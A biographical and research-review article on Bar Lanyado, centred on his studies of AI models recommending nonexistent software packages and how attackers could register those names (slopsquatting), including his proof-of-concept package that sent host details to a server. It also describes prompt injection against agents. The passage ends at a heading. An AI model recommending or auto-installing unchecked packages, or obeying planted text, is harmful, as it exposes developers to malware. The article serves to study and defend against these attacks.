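# Bar Lanyado: career and research on the security of generative AI

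## Who is Bar Lanyado, and how did he come to study AI?

Bar Lanyado is an Israeli researcher who leads security research at Lasso Security, a Tel Aviv company that sells protection to organisations using artificial intelligence. He became known in June 2023 for showing that ChatGPT sometimes recommended nonexistent software to programmers, and that an attacker could publish malicious software under the same name and wait for someone to install it. He has since turned to studying AI assistants, as well as agents and web browsers that act on a user's behalf.

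The software in question comes in packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers install by name, usually with one command. Developers download most packages from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for Node.js, where almost anyone can publish under an unused name. That openness also makes registries useful to attackers. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through code or tools they get from others. The attacker does not need to break into their computers, because the victims download and run the malicious code themselves.

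Lanyado worked on attacks of this kind before he published on AI, and the field has grown since. Google Cloud, using counts from the Open Source Security Foundation, reported that identified malicious open-source packages rose 1,444% between 2024 and 2025, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Google's analysts found that the classic form of the attack, in which an intruder tampers with a vendor's source code or update system, was still rare, with a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026.

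### Penetration testing and Vulcan Cyber

Lanyado had spent six years as a penetration tester and security researcher by June 2024, according to a biography published for a conference that month by OWASP, a nonprofit devoted to software security. That puts his start around 2018. A penetration tester breaks into systems with the owner's permission and reports the weaknesses. He had worked on mobile and web applications, supply-chain attacks and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The biography that Microsoft published for a 2025 conference gives "7+ years" and lists much the same subjects. Neither biography mentions an employer before Lasso, so they give only the subjects of his work for roughly the first five years.

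By June 2023 he was at Vulcan Cyber, on a research team called Voyager18, though his biographies do not give the date he joined. According to The Org, chief executive Yaniv Bar-Dayan launched the company in February 2018 with Roy Horev and Tal Morgenstern. It sold subscription software for managing vulnerabilities, the known flaws in the programs an organisation runs. Large organisations have far more of these than they can fix at once, and Vulcan's product was meant to manage each flaw from detection through to repair.

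Vulcan launched Voyager18 on 16 February 2023, less than four months before Lanyado's ChatGPT findings came out. According to SiliconANGLE's *New Vulcan Cyber research team focuses on cyber risk mitigation* (2023), the team mainly collected the best fixes for known vulnerabilities. Much of this work went into two free services. VulnRX was a searchable database with fixes and workarounds for more than 4,000 vulnerabilities, and MITRE Mapper linked individual flaws to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Vulcan Cyber (2023) billed Voyager18 as the first research team devoted exclusively to this sort of "remediation intelligence".

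A study of chatbot answers was an unusual project for a team like that, although Vulcan Cyber's page about the team also promised research on "new attack types". The team had a publicity function too. Yair Divinsky, who contributed to Lanyado's study, had a background in marketing and acted as a link between the researchers and Vulcan's marketing staff, according to his speaker biography on SC Media. Lanyado's post appeared on the company's blog and ended with an invitation to book a product demonstration. A lot of security research is published this way. Vulcan stood to gain from the attention its warning received, though that does not make the findings wrong.

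On 29 January 2025, Tenable, an American security firm, agreed to buy Vulcan for about $147 million in cash and $3 million in stock units, according to Tenable (2025). Tenable closed the purchase on 7 February and began merging Vulcan's technology into its platform, Tenable One. Lanyado had left Vulcan at least ten months earlier.

### From supply-chain attacks to ChatGPT

Lanyado (2023) wrote in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* that he and his colleagues began the research because they had seen ChatGPT generate web addresses, references, functions and whole code libraries that did not exist. Such output is usually called hallucination, meaning text from a language model that is plausible but false. In a package hallucination, a model recommends a package that does not exist.

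Following up an invented reference usually wastes a few minutes. An invented package name is worse because the first person to notice it can register it, and the next developer who gets the same recommendation will find a real package with that name.

Lanyado's other reason was that many developers were now taking their coding problems to ChatGPT. Previously they had searched the web and typically landed on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. He gave no figures for this shift, though his argument depends on it. Other people can see a bad recommendation on a public forum and object to it, but a chatbot's answer goes to one person, who may simply paste the install command.

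His background shows most clearly in what he compared the new attack with. The post lists five established ways of spreading malicious packages:

- typosquatting, or registering a likely misspelling of a popular package's name;
- masquerading, or imitating a trusted package;
- dependency confusion, in which a public package takes the name of a company's private one and the installation tool fetches the wrong copy;
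- hijacking a legitimate package;
- the trojan package, which does what it promises and hides malicious code alongside.

Lanyado argued that typosquatting and masquerading already look suspicious and that defenders can detect them. Both depend on resemblance to something real, so a defender can compare a new name with the names of popular packages. A hallucinated name need not resemble anything, and the developer hasn't mistyped it but copied it correctly from an answer that seemed competent. The malicious package itself was nothing new to someone with Lanyado's experience, but he had found another way of getting people to install it.

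He was less sure why the hallucinations happened. In the post, he attributed them to old training data. The version of ChatGPT he tested had been trained on material gathered up to September 2021, so it might recommend a package that had since disappeared. That can explain a deleted package, but hardly one that never existed. For those, he suggested the model might be guessing reasonable-sounding names from patterns in data from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. He did not test either explanation.

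Lanyado signed the post and listed Divinsky and Ortal Keizman as contributors. Security Boulevard's *ChatGPT Spreads Malicious Packages in AI Package Hallucination Attack* (2023) credited the text to all three.

### Lasso Security

Lanyado moved to Lasso Security between June 2023 and March 2024. The later limit comes from his *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a larger follow-up study on Lasso's blog dated 28 March 2024, in which he wrote that he had done the first study "while working at Vulcan Cyber". He also wrote that the first study was six months earlier, but more than nine months had passed, so his wording doesn't help narrow the range. The follow-up included a live experiment with a package he had uploaded himself. The Register dated the upload to December 2023, while the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in a short note with the same title as Lanyado's post, dated it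 to January. If Lanyado already worked at Lasso when he uploaded the package, he had joined by about the turn of the year, but he could have started the experiment before he changed jobs.

In any case, Lanyado joined Lasso early. Elad Schulman, Ophir Dror, Lior Ziv and Yuval Abadi founded the company in June 2023, the same month that Lanyado published his ChatGPT findings. Schulman, the chief executive, told the Israeli business site CTech in late 2024 that Lasso had eight employees besides the founders when war broke out on 7 October 2023, and that call-ups to the military reserves soon left five people working. CTech's *The Wiz of GenAI security?* reports that only two other companies were working on AI security when Lasso began. Lasso announced its first funding, $6 million, in November 2023.

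Lasso's early product was designed to stop employees from pasting salary spreadsheets, contracts and other people's CVs into ChatGPT. The software identifies such files and blocks the upload. Schulman gave the example of a credit card number, which older filters catch in digits but miss when someone types it out in words. Lasso also sells controls that keep companies' own chatbots on topic, so that a car maker's sales bot, for example, discusses only cars. Lasso Security's *Get to know Lasso* describes the whole as a system for discovering and monitoring an organisation's use of generative AI and responding to risks as they arise.

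Research in this area, including Lanyado's later work, also deals with AI agents and prompt injection. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and act in other systems on a user's behalf, for instance by sending an email or changing a file. In prompt injection, instructions are hidden in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Schulman used the term more loosely with CTech, for any crafted input that turns a model away from its purpose, including one typed straight into a chatbot. The combination worries security researchers because an agent that follows a planted instruction can do more than give a bad answer, as a chatbot might. If it has access to a bank account, for example, it can move the money.

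By 2026 agents had become central to Lasso's business. On 2 September it announced $30 million in new funding, bringing its total to more than $37 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026). Lasso also launched LEAP, a filter that checks AI requests and actions on ordinary processors, in under five milliseconds by Lasso's own benchmarks. The company's customers included BMW and the US Department of Homeland Security. Lasso said its revenue had grown more than 500% over the previous twelve months but gave no revenue figure, so the growth may have been from a small base.

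Lasso uses its research directly in developing what it sells. *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has a team that attacks customers' AI systems with their consent and passes the results to its product developers. In a job advertisement, *AI Security Researcher*, Lasso Security seeks someone to work with the product teams and influence the company's strategy. In *Lasso Research*, Lasso Security also commits to sharing newly discovered threats openly and lists Lanyado among its authors. Research on invented packages was a sideline at Vulcan, which managed known vulnerabilities, whereas Lasso's revenue depends on customers believing that AI systems are dangerous without extra protection. Lanyado's measurements can still be sound, but outside replication matters more for them now.

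Lasso promoted him, but the date is uncertain. The company billed him as "Security Researcher" for a webinar on 1 May 2024, and OWASP described him the same way that June. He was leading security research by the time of Microsoft's 2025 conference. His author page on Security Boulevard, a site that publishes writing by security professionals, still listed that role on 16 June 2026. But author biographies are often out of date, and his newest article there is from December 2025, so the page is only moderate evidence of what he was doing at the end of 2026.

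### Talks

The table lists Lanyado's known talks and webinars.

| Date | Event | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2023 | Vulcan Cyber webinar | The ChatGPT package findings, with a demonstration of the attack |
| 1 May 2024 | Lasso Security webinar, with Elad Schulman | *Liar Liar Pants on Fire: A Closer Look into AI Package Hallucination* |
| 27 June 2024 | OWASP Global AppSec, Lisbon | *AI Package Hallucination: Spreading Malicious Packages Using Generative AI* |
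| 2025 | BlueHat IL | *Copilot Confessions: Is Your Private Repository Actually Public?* |
| Dates unknown | Several BSides conferences | Titles unknown |

Lanyado announced the first webinar in his June 2023 post. Lasso Security's *Liar Liar Pants on Fire* (2024) gives the details of the second, and OWASP's (2024) conference schedule gives those of the Lisbon talk. Microsoft's biography mentions "multiple" appearances at BSides, a loosely connected group of security conferences run by local volunteers, but gives no further details.

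The talk at BlueHat IL, Microsoft's security conference in Israel, marked a change of subject from invented packages to private code that resurfaced through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Thinkst's catalogue of security talks lists it as *Copilot Confessions* (2025) but leaves the speakers' names blank. Lanyado was probably one of them, because he spoke at the conference that year, Microsoft's list of speakers places him directly before Dror, Lasso's chief product officer, and Lasso's researchers had worked on the subject. His Security Boulevard biography mentions no talk from 2026.

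Lanyado has said little in public about himself. The Register's article and ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* were both about his experiment, and the ITPro article presented the 2024 study as a sequel to the one from 2023. His own account of how he came to AI is a few paragraphs near the top of the Vulcan post, which explain why the team took up the question but not how he, a penetration tester, joined the team.

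## What did his tests of AI-recommended software packages find?

In June 2023 Lanyado reported that ChatGPT had recommended at least one nonexistent package for roughly 28% of his programming questions. In March 2024 he reported rates from 22% to 65% for four models, and said that an empty package he had published under one of the invented names had been downloaded more than 30,000 times. The rates are good evidence that models of that period often made up packages, but the downloads are weaker evidence that developers installed a package because a model had recommended it.

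### How the attack works

An attacker asks a chatbot questions that developers ask, checks which of the recommended packages don't exist, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. Anyone who then gets the same recommendation and runs the install command will install that code.

A typosquatter has to guess how people will mistype a popular package name, and catches only those who do. In this attack, the model gives invented names to anyone who asks. The attack works only if the model repeats a name, because otherwise nobody will look for the package the attacker has registered.

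Looking up a recommended package name in the registry gives little protection. If an attacker hasn't registered the name yet, the lookup fails and the developer moves on. Once an attacker has registered it, the package appears like any other, and public registries don't guarantee that the packages they host are safe.

### The 2023 test of ChatGPT

Lanyado and his contributors, Keizman and Divinsky, chose more than 40 subjects, including parsing, mathematics, web scraping and particular products, and took the first 100 Stack Overflow questions on each. They sorted the questions by programming language and kept only those that asked how to do something. They sent these to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, through its API, which lets a program send questions in bulk. After each answer, they asked for more packages that would solve the same problem. They then extracted the install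 commands from the replies and checked whether each package existed.

More than 40 of the 201 questions about Node.js (about 20%) and more than 80 of the 227 about Python (about 35%) drew answers recommending at least one unpublished package. Together, that is at least 28% of the 428 questions. The team counted over 50 unpublished package names for Node.js and over 100 for Python. They also collected questions about Go but did not report results for them.

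The follow-up question probably raised these rates. A developer who is happy with the first answer doesn't ask for a second list, and a model that has already named the obvious packages has to find less obvious ones. In the one exchange Lanyado published in detail, the prompt also told ChatGPT to return a package as an install command, which made it harder to answer that no package was needed. The method could also undercount invented names. A commenter in *Hallucination attack* (2024), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, pointed out that it misses any that someone else has already noticed and registered.

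In his 2024 post, Lanyado wrote that the first study had 457 questions, 29 more than the Vulcan post reported, and a rate of "almost 30%". A later, enlarged version could explain the difference. ITPro dated his original warning to both June and August 2023, which might reflect such a version, but no Vulcan update with the larger number is known. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, since 28% was a minimum.

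The team also simulated the whole attack. As the attacker, they asked ChatGPT how to connect Node.js to ArangoDB, a database. In reply to a second question, ChatGPT recommended a package named arangodb, which did not exist on npm. The database's official Node.js package is arangojs, according to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The team published their own arangodb package with a script that ran during installation and sent their server the computer's name, the package's name and the location of the package's folder. Then, playing the victim, they asked ChatGPT a similar question in a separate conversation, received the same recommendation, installed the package and saw the data arrive. A real attacker could have used such a script to steal passwords.

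The demonstration showed that the steps worked together, but it did not measure how often a stranger would follow them, because the researchers played the victim themselves. It inspired at least one imitation. In *ChatGPT Code Honeypot*, bermannoah produced a harmless arangodb package for Ruby, with a notice warning developers that it could have been malicious.

### The 2024 test of four models

In the follow-up, Lanyado wanted to know whether model makers had dealt with the problem and whether different models invented the same package names. He added Go, .NET and Ruby to the languages he tested and increased the number of subjects from about 40 to more than 100. He tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, and Cohere's Coral.

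He sent the questions through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and kept its default prompt, which includes an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know an answer. He expected this instruction to make invented packages less likely. He didn't report a comparison without the prompt, so its effect is unknown.

To measure repetition, he randomly picked 20 questions that had produced an invented package. He then asked each model every question 100 times. In the table, the hallucination rate is how often a model recommended a nonexistent package, and the repetition rate is how often it recommended the same invented package again.

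| Model | Hallucination rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14% |
| Cohere Coral | 29.1% | 24.2% |

In Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface*, Lanyado gave averages of 35% for hallucination and 18% for repetition. Gemini raised the hallucination average considerably, as the other three models averaged 25%. GPT-4 did no better than the older GPT-3.5, so a more capable model was not enough to fix the problem. GPT-3.5's rate was lower than the 28% of the year before, but Lanyado had changed the languages, subjects and prompt, so the drop can't be credited to OpenAI.

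#### What the percentages measure

Lanyado wrote that he had collected 2,500 questions, kept only the "how to" ones, and ended up with 47,803, which filtering alone can't produce. He may have expanded the original set, but he didn't describe doing so, and press reports differ on which number to use. The discrepancy matters little for the precision of the rates, because even with 2,500 questions the margin of sampling error on GPT-4's rate would be under two percentage points. It matters more whether the questions resemble what developers really ask, and a bigger sample doesn't help with that.

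Lanyado wrote that he "received 24.2% of hallucinations" from GPT-4 but did not say what the figure was a percentage of. Dark Reading described the rates as shares of conversations. In each conversation, Lanyado asked a coding question, requested a package for it, and then requested ten more. Dark Reading's description is close to the 2023 method and is probably right.

On that reading, the rates exaggerate the risk of any single recommendation. If a conversation produces eleven packages, each with the same independent chance of being invented, a chance of about 2.5% per package is enough for 24% of conversations to include an invented one. For Gemini, the equivalent chance per package is about 9%. These figures are only rough illustrations because real recommendations aren't independent, but a developer who took only the first suggestion probably faced a much lower risk than the table implies.

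The repetition rates have a similar gap, because Lanyado gave only averages. An average of 20% could mean that every question brought back its invented package one time in five, or that four of the 20 questions did so every time and the other 16 never did. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because anyone who asked one of those four questions would almost certainly get the invented name. Twenty questions is also a small sample, however often he repeated each one. Still, even at Gemini's 14%, about one in seven people who asked the question would get the name, which is plenty for an attacker who can register it for free.

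Lanyado told Dark Reading that quite different questions on a similar subject could lead a model to recommend the same invented package, and that he had seen this across many questions and several models. If so, the results from repeating identical questions 100 times understate an attacker's reach, but he did not publish how often reworded questions produced the same package.

Lanyado compared the package names invented by the four models and found 215 that all of them had in common. Gemini and GPT-3.5 shared the most names, and Cohere's model and GPT-4 shared the fewest. An attacker who registered one of the 215 would not need to know which of the four models a victim used. Lanyado did not investigate why the models invented the same names. Shared training material is an obvious possible explanation, especially if people had already made the same mistakes online.

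#### Names that attackers could not use

The share of conversations that included an invented package varied by language. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, GPT-4's share was 30.9% for Go, 28.7% for .NET, 25% for Python, 23.5% for Ruby and 19.3% for Node.js. Go and .NET had the highest rates but were also the hardest to exploit.

Go has no central registry. A Go package's name is in effect an address, which points to a private website or to a project under someone's account on a site such as GitHub. Lanyado found that many of the invented addresses pointed to a nonexistent project under an existing account, or to a web domain that somebody already owned. An outsider can't publish there. .NET has a central registry, but it reserves certain prefixes, such as Microsoft, Google and AWSSDK, for their owners, and many of the invented names began with a reserved prefix.

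It is uncertain how many names this rules out. DeepLearning.AI's article says that 2.9% of the Go prompts that produced an invented name were exploitable, and 21.2% of the .NET ones. The article's other figures for the languages are percentages of all prompts. If these two are as well, and also come from GPT-4, then attackers could have exploited about 9% of the Go prompts that produced an invented name and 74% of the .NET ones, and the reserved prefixes protected .NET developers much less than the article suggests. Python and Node.js have neither obstacle, so their rates of invented names are more worrying, even though they are lower.

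### The huggingface-cli experiment

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, offers a command-line tool for uploading and downloading them. During the 2024 study, models repeatedly gave users the command `pip install huggingface-cli` to install it. The pip program fetches Python packages from PyPI, which had no package of that name. Models gave this command when asked, for example, how to upload a model to Hugging Face, according to PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Package Hallucination*, which reproduces a record from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

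Lanyado uploaded an empty package named huggingface-cli to PyPI. PyPI's *HuggingFace integration* page lists it as version 0.1, with a 745-byte source file and no description. Many PyPI downloads come from automatic scanners, so he also uploaded a dummy package that nobody would install on purpose, blabladsa123, and used its downloads to estimate the automatic traffic. On this basis he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months, though he did not state the dummy's total or how he made the correction.

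Other accounts give different download totals. Dark Reading reports that Lanyado claimed more than 32,000, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, drawing on The Register's reporting, gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Nobody has explained the difference. The upload date is also uncertain. Lanyado published his post in late March, so a full three months of downloads would require an upload in December, not in January as Willison had it.

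Even the lower total is high for an empty package, but it counts downloads rather than people. Companies often use automated systems that reinstall a project's packages each time they build or test it, so one script that mistakenly includes the package could account for hundreds of downloads. A single dummy package is also a weak control, because scanners that look for imitations of well-known brands would be more likely to download huggingface-cli than blabladsa123.

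Lanyado then searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. The README, or introductory file, of an Alibaba research repository included instructions for installing it. DeepLearning.AI's article names GraphTranslator, apparently the Alibaba project, and reports that its README no longer mentions the package. Hugging Face had called the fake package in one of its projects and removed the call after Lanyado told the company. These cases are in some ways more telling than the download count, because developers had put the wrong name into real projects, where others could copy it.

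#### Did the downloads come from AI advice?

`huggingface-cli` is the real name of the tool, but not of the package. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide tells users to install `huggingface_hub[cli]` and then run the command `huggingface-cli`. Someone who had seen the command in a tutorial could easily guess that the package had the same name, without consulting any model. In the MetaFilter discussion, one commenter thought this an easy mistake to make, and another had run into the same mismatch.

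Some other installers do use the guessed name. In a later version of its guide, Hugging Face included `brew install huggingface-cli` as a correct command for Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac and Linux. A developer who knew that command could replace "brew" with "pip" and install Lanyado's package by mistake. But the version from around the start of the experiment doesn't mention Homebrew, so this mistake may explain few of the downloads he counted.

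The upload could also have helped the mistake persist. The wrong command had previously produced an error, which forced users to find the right one, but now it appeared to work. Many users would already have had the real tool, because it comes with huggingface_hub, a package on which 200,000 other libraries depend, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025). They could install an empty package and then run `huggingface-cli` successfully without noticing the mistake.

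The experiment did not establish how many of the downloads began with a model's answer. Models certainly recommended the package, and some developers probably followed that advice. But human error could have produced a large part of the total, and may also have been the source of the name in the models' answers. A better test would use an invented name that resembles no real tool or product, unlike arangodb and huggingface-cli, the two names Lanyado highlighted. Malicious code would run however a developer found the package, but the source of the downloads is the main question for anyone estimating how much danger AI had added.

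### His advice to developers

In 2023 Lanyado advised developers to check a package's creation date, download count, comments, stars, and accompanying notes, and to be cautious if anything seemed odd. In 2024 he added that they should check a model's answer against other sources whenever they weren't sure of it. For an unfamiliar package, he recommended looking at the size of its community, how well its developers maintained it, and whether it had known vulnerabilities, then running a full security scan before using it in a live product.

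This advice would have given mixed results for his own fake package. The package was new and had no description, which would have given a developer who opened its page good reason to stop, but its tens of thousands of downloads would have made it look popular. Lanyado acknowledged in 2023 that a malicious package can be hard to recognise if its author disguises the code or makes the package work as described. In such a case, the safest of his checks is to start from the tool's official documentation, which for huggingface-cli would have given the right command in one line.

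## Has later evidence borne out the package warning?

Later research has confirmed most of what Lanyado reported about the models. They still invent packages, and they often return the same invented name. Evidence that criminals have exploited this is much weaker. Several campaigns have resembled the attack he described, now called slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that language models tend to invent. But as of early December 2026, no publicly known case had been shown to involve both a criminal choosing a name because models invented it and a victim installing the package on a model's advice.

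### Do models still invent packages?

The largest test, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), appeared three months after Lanyado's second study. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the tasks came from Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the answers included an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task called for. They counted a package name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists of January 2024.

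Of the 2.23 million packages named in the models' output, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models, which anyone can download and run.

Spracklen and colleagues noted that Lanyado's rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were four to six times higher than theirs. But they counted the share of packages that were invented, whereas Lanyado probably counted the share of conversations that included an invented package. GPT-4 invented 4.05% of packages in their test, a rate that could produce Lanyado's 24% if each conversation named about eleven packages, so the two studies are compatible.

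They also tested Lanyado's suggestion that models might be recommending packages that had since disappeared. Of 76,489 different Python package names that the models invented, only 133 belonged to deleted packages. Confusion between languages was more common, as 8.7% of the names were real JavaScript packages.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which gave the same tasks to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59% in the 2024 study, so the rate for commercial models has hardly changed. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, about the same as the commercial models.

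The results are only loosely comparable, even though the tasks were the same. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines in the code rather than asking the models for lists of packages. The tasks had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. An earlier version of the paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but Churilov revised them after finding that many of the names counted as invented were correct references to real packages.

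Small open models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. But the figure in the title of Churchill (2026), *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, is the 19.7% average from 2024, which the open models of that time pushed up. That average is about four times the rate for the models Churilov tested.

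### Do they repeat the same names?

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name every time, and in 39% it never gave that name again. The average repeat rate was therefore at least 43%, higher than any of Lanyado's averages, which were between 14% and 24%, though the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models. Lanyado's averages could also include some names that nearly always recur and others that rarely do. Attackers can find the names that recur reliably by asking the same question a few times.

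Churilov ran each prompt only once, so the 2026 results don't show how often a model repeats itself, but they do show that models from different companies invent some of the same names. All five models invented the same 104 names, about 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study. Lanyado had found 215 names common to his four models. But in the 2024 study, 81% of invented names were each invented by only one model, so an attacker who wants to reach users of several models has fairly few names to choose from.

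More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a registered package. This weakens Lanyado's 2023 argument that invented names are harder to detect than misspellings because they need not resemble anything real. His argument holds for most invented names. In the 2024 study, only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. But many of the shared names, which have the widest reach, closely resemble real ones, so defenders can look for them in the same way as typosquatting.

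### Have criminals used it?

To prove that a malicious package is a case of slopsquatting, an investigator has to show, with more evidence than a plausible-sounding name, that models were producing the name before the attacker registered it and that the attacker chose it for that reason.

Churilov found some evidence of slopsquatting. Within about six months of the test, 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented were registered. At least one of those packages, on npm, contained malware, though the attacker may have thought of the name independently. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already hosted malware, but these are not evidence of slopsquatting because the malware predated the test.

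Churilov created a further test by mistakenly making the list of shared names public on 30 April 2026. It stayed up until November, and anyone looking for names to exploit could have copied it, but a package appeared under only one of the 104 names, and that package was empty. That rate, about 1%, was the same as for names Churilov had never published. The test could have detected only a large effect, but it gives no sign that criminals were collecting invented names on a large scale.

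Several reports of real attacks use the word more freely:

- In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a campaign that published its packages within 48 hours. They installed software that stole data and gave the attacker remote control. Despite the title, the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) calls the same campaign typosquatting.
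- Koi Security, a security company, reported in 2025 on PhantomRaven, a group of 126 npm packages that stole developers' credentials. Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* says the attackers relied on slopsquatting and puts the downloads at more than 86,000. That total has the same limits as the download count for Lanyado's fake package.
- Churchill describes a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package, and an engineer checked the source and found a project a few days old with almost no downloads. This would be the closest match to Lanyado's scenario, but the account doesn't name the package, so outsiders can't check it.
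- Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, gives ccxt-mexc-futures as a real-world case, citing a secondary article. The name reads like an add-on for ccxt, a real library for trading cryptocurrency, so this may be ordinary masquerading.

Other cases are demonstrations. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered react-codeshift, a package name that coding agents kept writing into code, apparently by joining the names of two real packages. According to *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), 237 GitHub repositories downloaded it within weeks, though this figure needs to be confirmed with Aikido's own data. That July, researchers used a related technique, "HalluSquatting", to run their own code through popular AI assistants (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*). They found nine platforms susceptible, according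 to *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026).

Criminals have also gotten models to recommend malware without relying on package names the models invent. 張 describes PromptMink, a campaign linked to North Korea, whose operators published packages with documentation written to make models recommend them.

### What coding agents change

In Lanyado's original scenario, a developer had to copy and run the install command, but an AI coding agent can run it without anyone reading the package's name. Park points out that OpenAI's Codex can do this in its automatic mode.

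Park's example still involved a person. Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before answering, for a simple web application. The project it produced was complete but crashed when Park ran it, and ChatGPT suggested installing a package called starlette-reverse-proxy to fix the error. PyPI had no such package, so the installation failed. If an attacker had already registered the name, the same command could have given the attacker control of the computer.

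Park then tested a range of models on 100 programming tasks and ran the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names through three coding tools. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, which Park had set up to consult current documentation and search the web, produced even fewer, but still some.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and some were unfair because they asked for libraries that PyPI did not have. A language model had written the tasks, with instructions to require the newest libraries. In three of the five examples that Park prints, every missing package came from the task itself. A careful agent should have noticed that the packages did not exist, but the agent tested had not invented their names, so the results are little evidence of how often agents invent package names in ordinary work.

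Agents can also look up every package before installing it, which a hurried developer may not bother to do. But this check can approve a package that an attacker has already registered, or a legitimate package that does the wrong job. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One of them, tabula, formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. A developer who wanted to extract tables from a PDF needed tabula-py. An agent therefore needs the fuller checks that Lanyado recommended to developers.

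### Defences

Registries already block some of the names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 invented Python package names, the team replied that its list of banned names and its spelling rules blocked all but 41. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names on the original list.

npm has also stopped running most packages' installation scripts automatically, according to Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. Lanyado's 2023 demonstration depended on such a script. The change makes installing a bad package less dangerous, but the attackers of August 2026 got around it by putting their malware in code that ran when a developer's program loaded the package.

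Other defences try to stop the model from inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues gave models a short list of relevant real packages before they answered, which cut the rate of invented packages from 26% to 13% for CodeLlama and from 16% to 12% for DeepSeek. Retraining DeepSeek on valid answers brought its rate down to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51% to 25%.

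Checking names during or after writing avoids that drawback. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model generates them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks the names in a finished answer. If one looks invented, the agent tries again with more randomness before passing the task to another model. The added randomness may keep the model from repeating the name, but Spracklen and colleagues found that it also leads to more invented names.

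Park recommends installing AI-suggested packages in a disposable environment with restricted network access, so that any malicious package that gets through can do less damage.

### How others received the work

Spracklen and colleagues traced the idea that models might recommend malicious packages to 2021, before Lanyado's work. An early assessment that year rated the risk as low but did not discuss invented names. They called Lanyado's 2024 post a "first approximation" of how common the problem was, and cited his huggingface-cli experiment as proof that the attack was viable. They chose not to publish any fake packages themselves, even empty ones, because they thought it would mislead people and undermine the registry.

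Academics were still citing the post in 2026, for example in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. Park also cites it, but mistakenly describes it as a follow-up to the Spracklen study, which came later.

Simon Willison brought Lanyado's findings to a wider audience of programmers in a short note. The note says the correct package for Hugging Face's tool is `huggingface[cli]`, but Hugging Face's own guide says `huggingface_hub[cli]`. Willison is an experienced programmer and made this mistake while warning about an incorrect package name, which makes it more plausible that human error produced many of the experiment's downloads.

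The American nonprofit MITRE also includes the research as a case study in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Entry 731 of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists Lanyado as a deployer. That label is misleading, since he had published an empty package to study the problem.

Lanyado called the attack "AI package hallucination", but researchers now generally use "package hallucination" for the model's mistake and "slopsquatting" for the attack that exploits it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on Mastodon, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The word was in use by April 2025, nearly two years after Lanyado's first post.

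## What has he found and argued about AI assistants and agents?

Besides his work on packages, Lanyado has studied what AI systems can access, including private code and a user's logged-in email account. He mainly argues that when an agent is connected to several systems, an attacker who plants text in one can act in the others. Independent researchers found much the same weakness in several AI browsers in 2026. Their tests support this argument better than his own demonstrations, which did not include success rates.

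### Exposed Hugging Face tokens

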